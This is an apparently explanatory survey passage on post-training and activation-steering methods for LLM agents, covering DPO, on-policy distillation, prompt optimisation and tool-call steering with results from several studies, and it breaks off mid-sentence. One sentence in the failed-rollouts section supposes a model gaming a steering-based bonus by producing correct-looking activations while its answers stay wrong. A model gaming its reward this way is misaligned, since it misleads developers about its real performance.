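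Some of the damage comes from training a model on text it wouldn't have written. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, tried to reduce this mismatch. Before training, they measured how the model's activations on each reference answer differed from its activations on its own answer to the same prompt. During SFT, they shifted the activations part of the way in that direction, so the weights had less of the difference to learn, and they removed the shift at test time. The best version beat ordinary LoRA fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons on Qwen models. For example, it raised Qwen3-4B's GSM8K score from 80.1 to 84.6 per cent. It helped Llama-3.2-3B much less at the default layer, and when they repeated one coding experiment with three random seeds, the gain was within the noise.

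Preference training makes use of failures as well. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), takes pairs of outputs to the same prompt, one better (y⁺) and one worse (y⁻), and minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x) ] )

Here π is the model in training, p₀ is the frozen starting model, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss reacts to a given change in the probabilities. The loss falls as the better output gains probability relative to the worse one. For an agent, the pair could be a successful and a failed attempt at the same task. DPO needs no new rollouts during training, but with a fixed set of pairs, the agent may end up in situations that none of the pairs covered, as with SFT.

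### A teacher that scores each token

On-policy distillation lets the student make its own mistakes and has a stronger model mark them. Thinking Machines describes a loop of four steps:

1. The student attempts a task, as in RL.
2. The teacher reads the attempt in one forward pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student wrote.
3. The training program gives each token the score log p_teacher − log p_student.
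4. It updates the student to make high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, then starts again with new attempts.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.01, the score is −3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero. In one example, the student answered a question about ice cubes in a frying pan using only arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher gave low scores to the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not to the wrong final answer, because it followed from what the student had already written. RL would have given the whole attempt a single bad score.

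On-policy distillation can take far less compute than RL. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen3 team, which started from a model that scored 55.0 per cent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. RL raised the score to 67.6 per cent with 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 per cent with 1,800. The 1,800 GPU-hours exclude the compute used to train the teacher model.

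Thinking Machines then ran its own version and raised a similar model's score from 60 to 70 per cent in about 150 updates. It estimates that SFT on 2 million examples would take 9 to 30 times as much compute to match this, but it extrapolated the SFT result from a smaller run. The higher figure includes the compute needed for the teacher to write those examples. Its estimate that RL would take about as much compute as this SFT run also depends on assumptions.

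A more controlled experiment separates finding a good strategy from passing it on. Thinking Machines trained a model with RL for 70 updates, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 updates, and the company estimates that this took 50 to 100 times less computing. On this account, most of the computing in RL goes into finding a good strategy, and a student that learns from a trained teacher doesn't have to repeat that search. The developer does need a trained teacher that can provide probabilities for text another model wrote, which many closed models don't offer.

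On-policy distillation lets an agent train without a grader and avoids the problem of groups in which every attempt gets the same score. It still needs an environment to execute the student's tool calls. Training can use unfinished attempts, which would help with slow tasks. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that success requires the teacher and student to have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher to have abilities beyond what the student has already seen in training. A higher test score alone isn't enough. Thinking Machines tested the method on maths and chat, and it remains unclear how well it works on long tasks.

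### An agent as its own teacher

Guo and colleagues removed the separate teacher too. In their method, the agent acts, and a slowly updated copy of the same model then receives both the action and the tool's result. Because it has the result, the copy can assign better probabilities to the action's tokens, and the agent is trained to match those probabilities without being given the result. A second training task has the agent predict what the tool will return, and neither task uses a grader.

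Self-distillation took less than half as long as GRPO, and the saving didn't reduce quality in this study, provided that the training included the prediction task:

| Method | 4B, retail | 8B, retail | 4B, apps | 8B, apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.2 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 22.6 |
| Self-distillation alone | 30.4 | 36.8 | 20.2 | 25.0 |
| GRPO | 33.3 | 39.1 | 28.6 | 32.1 |
| Self-distillation with prediction | 38.7 | 43.2 | 32.1 | 35.7 |

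The numbers are success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The full method also kept the smaller model's retail conversations at 10.4 turns, whereas GRPO lengthened them. General knowledge and instruction following stayed almost unchanged under the full method, but self-distillation alone lowered the smaller model's MMLU score from 59.6 to 58.0. When Guo and colleagues also gave the simpler method's teacher the correct outcome of each retail task, the smaller model's success rate dropped from 30.4 to 22.5 per cent.

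The retail results may understate what GRPO achieved. A task counts as solved if any of four attempts succeeds, but as the first section explained, RL often improves the first attempt more than the best of several. An agent normally gets one attempt at a customer's request, so comparing first attempts would show whether the new method outperforms GRPO in practice.

### Using rollouts that all failed

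RL could also use less compute by wasting fewer rollouts. GRPO scores a rollout with reward r as (r − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. When all eight attempts in a group fail, every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

Chen and colleagues used a steering vector to rank failed rollouts. They computed it from 500 samples in total, subtracting the average activation over wrong rollouts from the average over correct ones, and then kept it fixed. During GRPO, each wrong rollout received a small bonus or penalty depending on how far its activations pointed in the vector's direction. This produced gains of 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points on two sets of maths problems across three models. On code, one model improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. These RL results appear to come from single runs, so the smallest gains could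 be noise.

The method still needs eight rollouts per task, but it gets some information from groups that would otherwise provide none. A model could in principle exploit it by learning to produce activations that look correct while its answers stay wrong. Chen and colleagues limited this risk by keeping the bonus small and never applying it to correct rollouts.

### Turning rollouts into text

Prompt optimisation changes an agent's instructions and leaves its weights as they are. The agent attempts some tasks, a language model reads the transcripts and suggests better instructions, and the developer keeps the suggestions that work. A transcript can show that the agent ignored a price limit or clicked the wrong menu, whereas ordinary RL reduces the whole attempt to a score. Prompt optimisation might therefore need far fewer attempts than RL. It also works on closed models, which makes it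 the cheapest alternative to RL for most developers.

Zhao and colleagues' system, StepLearn, writes advice while the agent is still working. After an error, a change of page or several steps without progress, a small second model may write a rule with three parts: when it applies, what to do and what should happen as a result. For example, if the agent chose a search result that broke one of the user's conditions, the rule might be to check every condition before choosing another. The agent can use the rule from its next step onwards.

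A new rule must pass a test before the agent can use it. The system keeps the rule hidden from the agent, waits for a later episode in which the agent happens to take the kind of action the rule covers, and checks whether the predicted result follows. In the basic version, the predictions must be correct in at least two episodes and at least 67 per cent of the time.

Zhao and colleagues compared this with training on the same open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The table shows success rates in per cent. For the methods that learn through text, the scores are averages over five attempts at every task.

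| Method | Website tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 25.0 | 66.4 |
| SFT | 32.9 | 58.5 |
| RL without correct answers | 37.9 | 73.5 |
| Past attempts added to the prompt | 43.2 | 76.4 |
| Reflexion (written self-criticism) | 44.4 | 68.4 |
| EvoTest (revises the agent's configuration) | 55.6 | 83.9 |
| StepLearn | 57.8 | 88.1 |

The text methods scored much higher than RL here, but the comparison doesn't show that they are better in general. On the website tasks, the RL method had no correct answers to learn from, while StepLearn could use feedback from the environment. The text methods could also learn from earlier attempts at the same tasks they were scored on. Adding past attempts to the prompt beat both trained models, which suggests that repetition explains some of the advantage. Repetition can't explain all of it, because StepLearn scored 54.8 per cent on the first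 round of website tasks and 86.6 per cent on the first round of household tasks, although it already had notes from other tasks in the same set.

Guo and colleagues compared GRPO, using a proper grader, with Mem0, a text method that stores and retrieves notes from past interactions, and Mem0 did clearly worse. It lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on retail tasks from 27.2 to 19.2 per cent. When Mem0 had access to the correct outcomes, the rate was 27.4 per cent, about the same as without Mem0, while GRPO raised it to 33.3 per cent. The 8-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Small models may be worse at writing useful notes or following them, but Mem0 is also a different system from StepLearn, so model size may not explain the result.

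Written rules can make an agent worse, much as bad training can. When Zhao and colleagues removed the safeguards that discard unhelpful rules, GPT-5-mini's success rate on household tasks fell from 81.3 per cent in the fourth round to 67.9 per cent in the fifth. A developer can read and delete a bad rule, though, unlike a change to the weights.

StepLearn also adds to the cost of every attempt, whereas RL training is a one-time cost. Running GPT-5-mini on 775 attempts at the website tasks cost $23.80 without learning and $31.10 with StepLearn, a difference of a little under one cent per attempt. Training the open model with RL for the same tasks cost $76. StepLearn's extra cost would reach that amount after about 8,000 attempts, though the two figures come from different models. Adding past attempts to the prompt, a cruder method, raised GPT-5-mini's bill for the household tasks from $43.60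 to $188.80 because the model had to reread the extra text many times.

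## How does activation steering change an agent's tool use?

Building a steering vector can take as little as a few thousand forward passes and doesn't require a grader. Applying it takes a few thousand additions per token, which is negligible next to the billions of multiplications in the forward pass. The vector gives the developer control over something narrow, such as how readily the model calls a tool.

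### Building a vector and adding it

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour, such as requests on which the model calls a tool and requests that it answers directly.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activation h at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt.
3. Average each set and subtract: v = mean(h, calls) − mean(h, no calls).
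4. During inference, replace the activation at that layer with h' = h + αv.

A positive steering coefficient α makes tool calls more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner et al., 2023) introduced the addition step under the name activation addition. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky et al., 2024) computed the vector by averaging the difference in activations over many contrasting pairs of prompts, a method now known as CAA.

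As a toy example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, x and y. The average activation is (2, 1) on requests where the model calls a tool and (0, 1) where it doesn't, so the difference is v = (2, 0). Suppose also that the later layers turn the activation into a score, or logit, of 1.5x − 2 for calling a tool, and the function σ from the previous section converts that logit into a probability. A new request has the activation (0.5, 3), which gives a logit of −1.25 and a 0.22 probability of a tool call. Adding v moves the activation to (2.5, 3) and raises the probability to 0.85, while subtracting v lowers it to 0.01. The second number stays at 3 in both cases, so whatever it encodes about the request is unchanged.

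Two variants set the activation's component along v to a fixed value instead of shifting it. If v̂ is v scaled to length one, clamping to a target c means

h' = h − (h · v̂)v̂ + c v̂

and ablation is the case c = 0, which removes the component entirely. In the toy case, ablation moves the activation to (0, 3) and lowers the call probability to 0.12.

Clamping also erases differences between requests. Suppose a second request has x = −0.5. Adding v gives call probabilities of 0.85 for the first request and 0.56 for the second, so the first is still more likely to trigger a call. Clamping both to x = 2 gives each a probability of 0.73. Ablation can sometimes make a call more likely. For a request with x = −1, it raises the probability from 0.03 to 0.12. Something similar happens in real models, as described below.

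### Choosing the layer, the position and the strength

Developers find a good layer to steer by testing different layers. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) added a tool-use vector at each layer of Qwen3-4B in turn and measured the change, in nats, in the log-probability of the token that opens a tool call. A change of one nat multiplies or divides the token's probability by about 2.7. Before layer 7, even steering at α = ±4 changed the log-probability by less than 2 nats. Layers 21 to 24 gave the strongest regular control. At layer 22, going from α = −4 to α = 4 changed the log-probability by 37 nats, and about 80 per cent of that change occurred between α = −2 and α = 2.

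Steering at later layers had large but erratic effects. At layer 27, α = −2 lowered the log-probability by 11.6 nats and α = −4 lowered it by only 3.9, so doubling the strength shrank the effect by about two-thirds. A developer therefore can't assume that stronger steering in the same direction will produce more of the same behaviour. The search takes little compute because it needs only forward passes, but the researchers still confirmed their choice by letting the model generate text.

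The effect of steering also depends on which tokens it is applied to. Gong and colleagues changed one activation, at the last token of the prompt, whereas Chen, Siu and colleagues added their vector at every token. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, compared token positions in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, using a vector meant to make the agent act more independently. Adding the vector while the model read the prompt changed the agent's behaviour, but adding it only while the model wrote had no detectable effect. Yap tested this with one vector at two strengths, and the model has an unusual architecture, so other models may differ.

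### One direction for calling any tool

Chen, Siu and colleagues built their vector without any labels. They gave the model a web search tool, a calculator and a Python tool, and a system prompt that allowed tools without requiring them. Each query q then received the score

s(q) = log p(t* | prompt containing q)

where t* is the token that opens every tool call. One forward pass gives the score, with no need to generate an answer.

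The queries came in equal parts from PopQA, which asks about often obscure facts, GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and puzzles about sorting words and working out dates. Within each type, the highest-scoring 10 per cent of queries went into one set and the lowest-scoring 10 per cent into the other. Balancing the types keeps the vector from simply separating trivia from arithmetic. However, the score only measures what the model tends to do, not whether a call would help.

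On 600 test questions, Qwen3-4B called a tool 7 per cent of the time without steering and 82 per cent at α = 2. The researchers repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Gemma-4-E4B and gpt-oss-20b, computing a separate vector for each. At α = −2, all five models stopped calling tools. At α = 2, every model except Qwen3-4B called one on every question. Unlike Qwen3-4B, the 30-billion-parameter model already called tools often without steering, on 83 per cent of questions.

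The vector had little effect on which tool the model chose. At α = 2, Qwen3-4B used search for all of its calls on factual questions, the calculator for 99 per cent on maths, and Python for 90 per cent on the puzzles. Gemma and gpt-oss rarely chose Python at any strength, so steering didn't correct their existing bias against it.

With live search, steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA from 0.29 to 0.56, at about 1.1 searches per question. In a separate comparison of all five models, every model gained accuracy, and the best accuracies were between 0.44 and 0.52. The paper's main text doesn't explain why that range excludes the 0.56.

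These test questions came from the 10 per cent of PopQA with the least-viewed subjects, such as which country a minor river is in. Searching is nearly always right on such questions, and 1.1 searches per question is close to always searching. A simple script that searches before every answer might have done as well, but the paper compares steering only with prompts and the unsteered model.

The comparison with prompting is also incomplete. A search-heavy system prompt warned the model that obscure facts are easy to get wrong from memory and encouraged it to check them. Steering with this prompt reached an accuracy of 0.58, only 0.02 higher (four questions out of 200) than steering with the neutral prompt. The paper plots results for the search-heavy prompt alone but never states its accuracy, which is needed to tell whether adding steering improves on the prompt.

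The case for steering is stronger if it adds tool calls only where the model needs them. On PopQA questions of varying popularity, steering Qwen3-4B added calls mainly for obscure subjects. This is encouraging because the unsteered model was almost equally unlikely to open a call at every level of popularity. The paper reports a similar link in Gemma, which without steering searched for 95 per cent of obscure questions and 69 per cent of popular ones. Ablating the direction raised these rates to 99 and 97 per cent. The researchers conclude that the direction encodes the model's estimate of its own knowledge. But both rates were close to 100 per cent after ablation, so the gap would have shrunk whatever the direction encoded.

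### Tools the vector had never seen

Chen, Siu and colleagues also tested the vector on six tools they had not used to build it: translation, weather, unit conversion, email, database queries and stock prices. At α = −2, it lowered the log-probability of a call by 20 to 27 nats, which makes a call about 500 million times less likely, or more. It worked better than a vector built from each tool's own queries and scaled to the same length for all but database queries, where it was 12 per cent weaker.

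This test measured only suppression. It used template requests that clearly needed the tool, and the model had one tool available at a time. The test doesn't show that a positive α would make an agent send emails at the right moments.

Gong and colleagues provide some evidence in the other direction. They rescaled their coding vector and applied it to web search, database queries and email. In Qwen3-8B, adding the vector produced a tool call on all 300 test prompts that had not led to one, and subtracting it stopped every call on the matching prompts. A random vector of the same length changed none of the decisions. The transfer was weaker in some other models, and in IBM's Granite-3.3-8B the vector changed only 43 per cent of decisions.

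### What clamping and ablation reveal

If the component along v fully determined whether the model calls a tool, clamping it should work as well as adding v. Chen, Siu and colleagues tested this on 150 mixed questions. They set each clamp's target in standard deviations from the component's average without steering.

| Intervention | Qwen3-4B call rate | Gemma-4-E4B call rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.37 |
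| Clamp at −2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Clamp at 0 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Clamp at +2 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Clamp at +3 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Ablation | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Gemma behaved much as the simple picture predicts. Qwen3-4B reached only 0.16 with the clamp at +3, compared with 0.82 when the researchers added the vector at α = 2 on their larger set of questions. They suggest that the decision also depends on details of each query that clamping removes, as in the toy case with two requests. The clamp may also have changed the activations less than adding the vector did.

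Ablation raised the call rate in both models because their average component along v was negative. Setting it to zero therefore moved the activations towards calling, as it did for the request at x = −1. In the first toy example, ablation lowered the probability of a call.

Gong and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why removing the component increases calls. The prompt template already makes Qwen3-8B likely to call tools. Words like "discuss" then activate features that oppose the tool-call direction, while words like "write" have little effect on the tendency to call tools. Switching off five of these opposing features, out of 655,360 features across four layers, raised the call rate on "discuss" requests from zero to 25.5 per cent. If this explanation is right, the vector largely measures how strongly tool calls are being suppressed. A developer who removes the component to get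 more calls may therefore remove suppression that is appropriate for some requests.

### Steering only at headings

In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) apply the steering vector more locally. Their agent starts every step with a heading made of three hash signs and a word such as Reasoning, Code, Search or AskUser. They add the vector only at the hash signs, when the model is about to choose the word.

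They had GPT-4o write 60 structured example transcripts and ran each target model over them. In each transcript, they subtracted the average activation at the tool headings from the average at the Reasoning headings, then averaged the differences. This vector points away from the tool, so adding it at α = 1 suppresses calls. Llama-3.1-8B gave these results on maths problems and on questions that need current information:

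| Condition | Maths accuracy | Calls per maths problem | Accuracy on time questions | Calls per time question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 51.0 | 1.93 | 56.0 | 2.05 |
| Vector added | 48.3 | 0.35 | 45.0 | 1.50 |
| Vector ablated | 48.8 | 2.25 | 44.0 | 3.87 |

On maths, steering removed 82 per cent of the tool calls and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, so most of the calls had contributed little. Accuracy fell further for Mistral-Small, which went from 1.55 calls to 0.13 and lost 10.6 points.

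Llama's accuracy on time-dependent questions fell by 11 points when steering reduced its searches, and by 12 points when ablation nearly doubled them (last row of the table). This casts doubt on the researchers' explanation that the model needed the searches that steering removed. In the other four models, accuracy also fell by similar amounts whether the intervention was meant to suppress calls or encourage them. Mistral-Nemo lost 12 points under suppression although its number of calls barely changed, from 1.19 to 1.20.

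A difference in prompts may explain part of the loss. The unsteered runs in the table used a prompt from an earlier benchmark, while the steered runs used the new prompt with headings. The appendix has a fairer comparison for Llama on maths, with the heading prompt in both conditions. Steering cut calls from 3.15 to 0.225, and accuracy fell from 50.8 to 49.5 per cent. This is stronger evidence for suppressing needless calls in maths than the main table provides. The ablated model made 2.25 calls, so if its runs also used the heading prompt, ablation reduced Llama's calls on maths instead of increasing them. The appendix has no matching comparison for time-dependent questions.

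The researchers also tested whether the vector only suppresses the word "Code". The vector still reduced calls by 70 per cent when they renamed the heading "Action_B", and by 56 per cent when they renamed it "Execute". Its effect is therefore not limited to one word, although the size of the effect depends on the heading's wording.

### Do the models have a single tool-use direction?

The two papers, which the same five researchers wrote and which appeared about seven weeks apart in July and August 2026, describe the direction quite differently. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates* presents a single linear direction that works across tools. *Controlling Tool Use* reports that activations at tool headings are spread out, with two clusters, and do not line up consistently with the vector. It also finds that the vectors for different tools have little in common.

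That last finding rests partly on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities between the vectors for code, search and asking the user ranged from 0.32 to 0.64. These numbers are hard to interpret because every vector runs from the same average over Reasoning headings to the average for its tool. Two such vectors would have a similarity of about 0.5 even if their tool averages were unrelated, provided all the averages were about equally long.

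The findings about transfer can both be true. A vector with a similarity of 0.5 to a tool's own direction still pushes half as hard along it, and a developer can double α to compensate. The researchers also took their measurements at different points. In the August paper, they compared activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything. In the July paper, they compared headings in the middle of a transcript, after earlier reasoning and tool results, where one would expect more variation.

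The July paper also shows that the best direction for reading a decision may be a poor one for changing it. In Llama-3.1-70B, a linear probe separated Code headings from Reasoning headings with an AUC of 1.000, compared with 0.945 for the plain difference of averages. But steering along the probe's direction left 1.24 calls per maths problem, while steering along the difference of averages left 0.24. A random vector of the same length left 1.68. A developer therefore has to test a vector by steering with it, because a high AUC doesn't guarantee that it works.

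### Changing which tool the agent calls

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) steered models' choice between tools. They averaged the activations from two or three example requests for each tool, then subtracted tool A's average from tool B's to get a vector that pushes the model's choice from A towards B. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering with these vectors switched the call to the intended tool for 56 to 78 per cent of pairs drawn from a list of 15 tools. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1 per cent of cases.

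The method often failed when tools resembled each other. It never switched between sending an email and sending a message, because the averages for the two were almost parallel. On ToolBench, a set of real APIs, it switched 23 to 37 per cent of pairs in these eight models. It usually reached the right domain, such as finance, but not the right API within it.

Some of the failures occur because the model writes a tool's name one token at a time. Wu and colleagues changed the activation once, at the last layer, which affects only the first token the model writes. Four tools had names beginning with "get", such as get_weather and get_news, so steering from one to another left the first token unchanged, and the model then completed the original name. Giving each tool a name with a different first token fixed this problem.

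Steering a model towards a different tool can produce a call that is valid in form but useless. When the researchers steered Gemma 3 4B towards the calculator on a request to translate "hello" into French, it called the calculator with the expression translate('hello', 'fr').

### How too much steering breaks tool calls

Tool calls must follow a strict format, so steering that would make ordinary prose only a little odd can make a call unusable. At α = 3, Qwen3-4B began to produce malformed calls in the set-up where it had been most likely to use its tool. At high strengths, Gemma and gpt-oss called tools that didn't exist. These failures still count as successes in the call rate, which is based only on the token that opens a call.

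Steering an agent to make fewer calls can likewise do damage that the call count doesn't show. In one of the July experiments, Llama-3.1-8B wrote its actions in JSON, a structured data format, and the researchers steered it with a vector built from JSON transcripts. Calls fell by 72 per cent, but accuracy fell from 33 to 1 per cent because the output was often malformed. A vector built from the headings and applied to the same JSON agent removed 64 per cent of the calls and left accuracy almost unchanged.

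When steering does damage, a smaller α isn't always better. Yap steered an agent to use tools more eagerly in 50 short scenarios. At α = 2, the share of scenarios without any tool call rose from 38 to 58 per cent, the opposite of the intended effect. At α = 3, the agent made 4.26 calls per scenario, up from 1.34, and 88 per cent of them were web searches. Someone who tried only α = 2 would have concluded that the vector didn't work.

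Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, found that constant steering could make a model repeat a single word. Xie's remedy is to weaken the push as the model writes:

α_t = α / (1 + ωt)^k

Here t is the number of tokens written so far, and ω and k control how fast the strength falls. In maths problems, the vector could start step-by-step reasoning this way, and the model then continued by itself. For an agent, the count would probably have to restart at every step, since its next decision about a tool may come hundreds of tokens later. Gong and colleagues steer only at the point of decision. This avoids steering the model while it writes the function name and arguments, but the steering has to be strong enough to work at that one point.

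### Directions from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Some entries, called features, seem to correspond to recognisable ideas, and a developer can use one as a steering vector. Such a vector is easier to interpret than one computed as a difference of averages.

Inspecting features doesn't guarantee a better steering vector. When Xie tried to make Gemma-2-9B write JSON without asking for it in the prompt, a difference of averages succeeded 97.6 per cent of the time and the best single feature 43.9 per cent. Adding the word "JSON" to the prompt succeeded 67.1 per cent of the time. For lower-case text, the difference of averages reached 95.6 per cent, a feature 92.2 per cent and a direct instruction 80.0 per cent. On maths reasoning, the features did better than the difference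 of averages. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

Yap trained probes on features and converted their weights back into directions in the residual stream to use as steering vectors. Probes for eagerness to use tools and willingness to take risks fitted their labels almost equally well, but only the tool-use vector made the agent act more. Yap also found that five vectors, each meant for a separate trait, mostly shifted the agent between acting and asking the user. The independence vector raised actions per scenario from 0.30 to 2.10 and lowered questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12. Steering an agent to search more could therefore also make it ask less often before it acts.

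### What happens over a long episode

Most of this evidence comes from short tasks. The PopQA agent needed about one search, and the heading experiments averaged fewer than five calls per problem. Gong and colleagues used customer-service transcripts with up to 15,690 tokens of context and 43 tools, but they changed one decision at a time and didn't measure whether the agent completed the task. Wu and colleagues say steering inside agent loops "remains untested" for their method.

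Steering can cause problems in long episodes that don't show up in a single decision. If it kept the chance of a call at 82 per cent on every step, the agent would make 4.6 calls on average before it replied without one and stopped. At 100 per cent, it would never stop by itself. The real probability will vary because tool results change the context, but tests on questions that need only one look-up can't show how. Rare malformed calls and a probe's false alarms also add up over many steps. A fixed α steers just as strongly when a call is dangerous as when it is useful, which is one reason to let a probe decide when to steer.

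Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, steered agents through complete multi-step tasks in four simulated environments, which involve household chores, online shopping, science experiments and moving around a grid. They built the steering vectors by contrasting good and bad behaviour in past attempts, so the vectors were meant to improve the agent's work generally, not to set its rate of tool calls. The table shows average scores over the four environments.

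| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| One fixed vector (CAA) | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| A vector built for each task | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written workflows in the prompt | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
| Workflows and a vector for each task | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

The fixed vector lowered the average score for all three models, although it sometimes helped in one environment. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the success rate on household tasks from 39.6 to 47.0 per cent but cut the shopping score from 46.3 to 20.7. A vector averaged over many kinds of task may contain little that is useful for any one of them.

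Building a vector for each task worked better. The system finds similar past tasks and combines their stored activations, comparing either successful attempts with failed ones or useful steps with repeated and invalid ones. The agent must first attempt tasks in the environment, so the method loses part of steering's cost advantage. Written workflows still scored higher on average than the vectors alone with all three models, and adding the vectors to the workflows raised scores by another 1.8 to 4.0 points.

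## Why does steering work on some inputs and models and not on others?

A steering vector can improve the average result while making the result worse on many inputs. Suppose it raises the logit of the wanted answer by 3 on 60 inputs and lowers it by 2 on another 40. The average rises by 1, so a developer who looks only at the average would think the vector works.

### What the average hides

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to study the effect of steering input by input. They used 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about a model's traits and attitudes, and built a vector for each dataset by subtracting one average activation from another. For every question, they measured how far the logit of the wanted answer exceeded that of the other answer at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5,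 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is positive if the vector shifts the model towards the wanted answer on that question, and negative if it shifts the model away from it.

On several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. Some datasets split into two clusters, with the vector moving one the right way and the other the wrong way.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, using seven ways of writing the prompts that produce the vector. All seven moved the model's answers in the intended direction on average, but answers to about a third of all questions moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 per cent on one dataset to 50 per cent on another.

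These figures overstate how often steering makes the answer worse. If the wanted answer leads by 5 and steering cuts the lead to 4, the question counts as a failure even though the model still gives the wanted answer. Both studies also used multiple-choice questions without tools. Some agent decisions, such as the tool calls in Gong and colleagues' coding prompts, are far easier to steer.

### Examples that differ in more than one way

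Subtracting two averages captures every systematic difference between the two sets of examples. If the requests that lead to tool calls are also longer, the vector will partly encode length.

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in two gambling games. In one, the player turns over cards for a reward and risks a loss, and in the other, the player pumps up a balloon that may burst. Some of the steering vectors came from instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible", which mention both risk and quantity.

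The researchers built twelve directions for surface features, including quantities, wording and response format, and removed these directions from the vectors. The instruction vectors then kept only 32 per cent of their effect on the models' choices, too little to distinguish them from random vectors at any strength tested. Vectors built from the models' own choices in the games kept 74 per cent of their effect.

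The lost effect may not have been entirely spurious. Taking more risk in the card game means turning over more cards, so removing the quantity direction may also remove part of the intended behaviour, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, a vector that mostly makes an agent choose smaller numbers won't help a developer who wants it to be cautious in general, for example about deleting files.

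Balancing the examples helps but doesn't guarantee a clean vector. Tan and colleagues randomised whether the wanted answer was A or B, so the difference between the letters should cancel in the average. Steering still worked better towards B on one dataset and towards A on another. This bias explained much of the variation between questions on some datasets but little on others. It may therefore come from how the model responds to the vector as well as from the vector itself.

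### Behaviours that have no single direction

A steering vector can also fail because the behaviour corresponds to different directions on different inputs. Suppose the change that produces the behaviour is (4, 1) on half the inputs and (−2, 1) on the other half. The steering vector is their average, (1, 1). Its dot products with the two changes are 5 and −1, so it moves the first half of the inputs towards the behaviour and the second half away from it, even though its average effect is positive.

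Braun and colleagues looked for this pattern in real activations. For each pair of examples, they computed the cosine similarity between the difference in the pair's activations and the final steering vector. In the toy case, the two values are 0.86 and −0.32. Datasets with higher similarities had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Steering also worked better when the positive and negative activations formed separate clusters along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that both relationships are statistically significant. A developer can calculate the similarity and the separation from the activations recorded to build the vector, before steering the model.

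Collecting more examples won't solve this problem, because it makes the average more precise without making the directions being averaged more alike. Braun and colleagues found that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely from sample to sample, while vectors built from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with similarities above 0.99. When they changed the style of the prompts but kept the same questions, the similarities between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, even though the vectors performed about equally well.

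Kocielnik and colleagues derived steering vectors from the models' own choices in a game. The vectors had large effects in that game but kept only 7 per cent of that effect in the other game. The models don't seem to have one direction that controls behaviour in both games, even though people would describe both as tests of risk-taking.

One remedy is to compute a different change to the activations for each input. *COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) estimates how one step of training on a few examples would alter the activations for the current prompt, then adds that change without training the model. The version that adapts to the prompt needs two forward passes instead of one, and it may have to store as many extra numbers as the model has weights.

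### One strength for every input and token

Even when the direction is right, inputs differ in how strongly they respond. Suppose two requests both need their logit raised by 2, and the vector raises one by 4 per unit of α and the other by 0.5. The first needs α = 0.5 and the second α = 4. At α = 4, the first request's logit rises by 16, eight times as much as needed, which could damage the rest of the output. Tan and colleagues found that slopes do vary between inputs in this way, but they measured only the choice between two answers, so they couldn't detect such damage.

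The right strength also varies within a single reply. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied this by treating a prompt as a form of steering. They first had a model write a reply with an added instruction, for example to be sycophantic. They then ran the model over the same reply with and without the instruction and subtracted the activations at each token:

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

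Adding Δᵢ at token i would exactly reproduce the prompt's effect at that layer. A constant vector could do this only if Δᵢ were the same at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, Δᵢ was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and other models and traits showed similar patterns. A constant vector therefore substantially changes activations at tokens that a prompt would leave almost unchanged.

Their alternative keeps one direction but sets its strength separately at each token:

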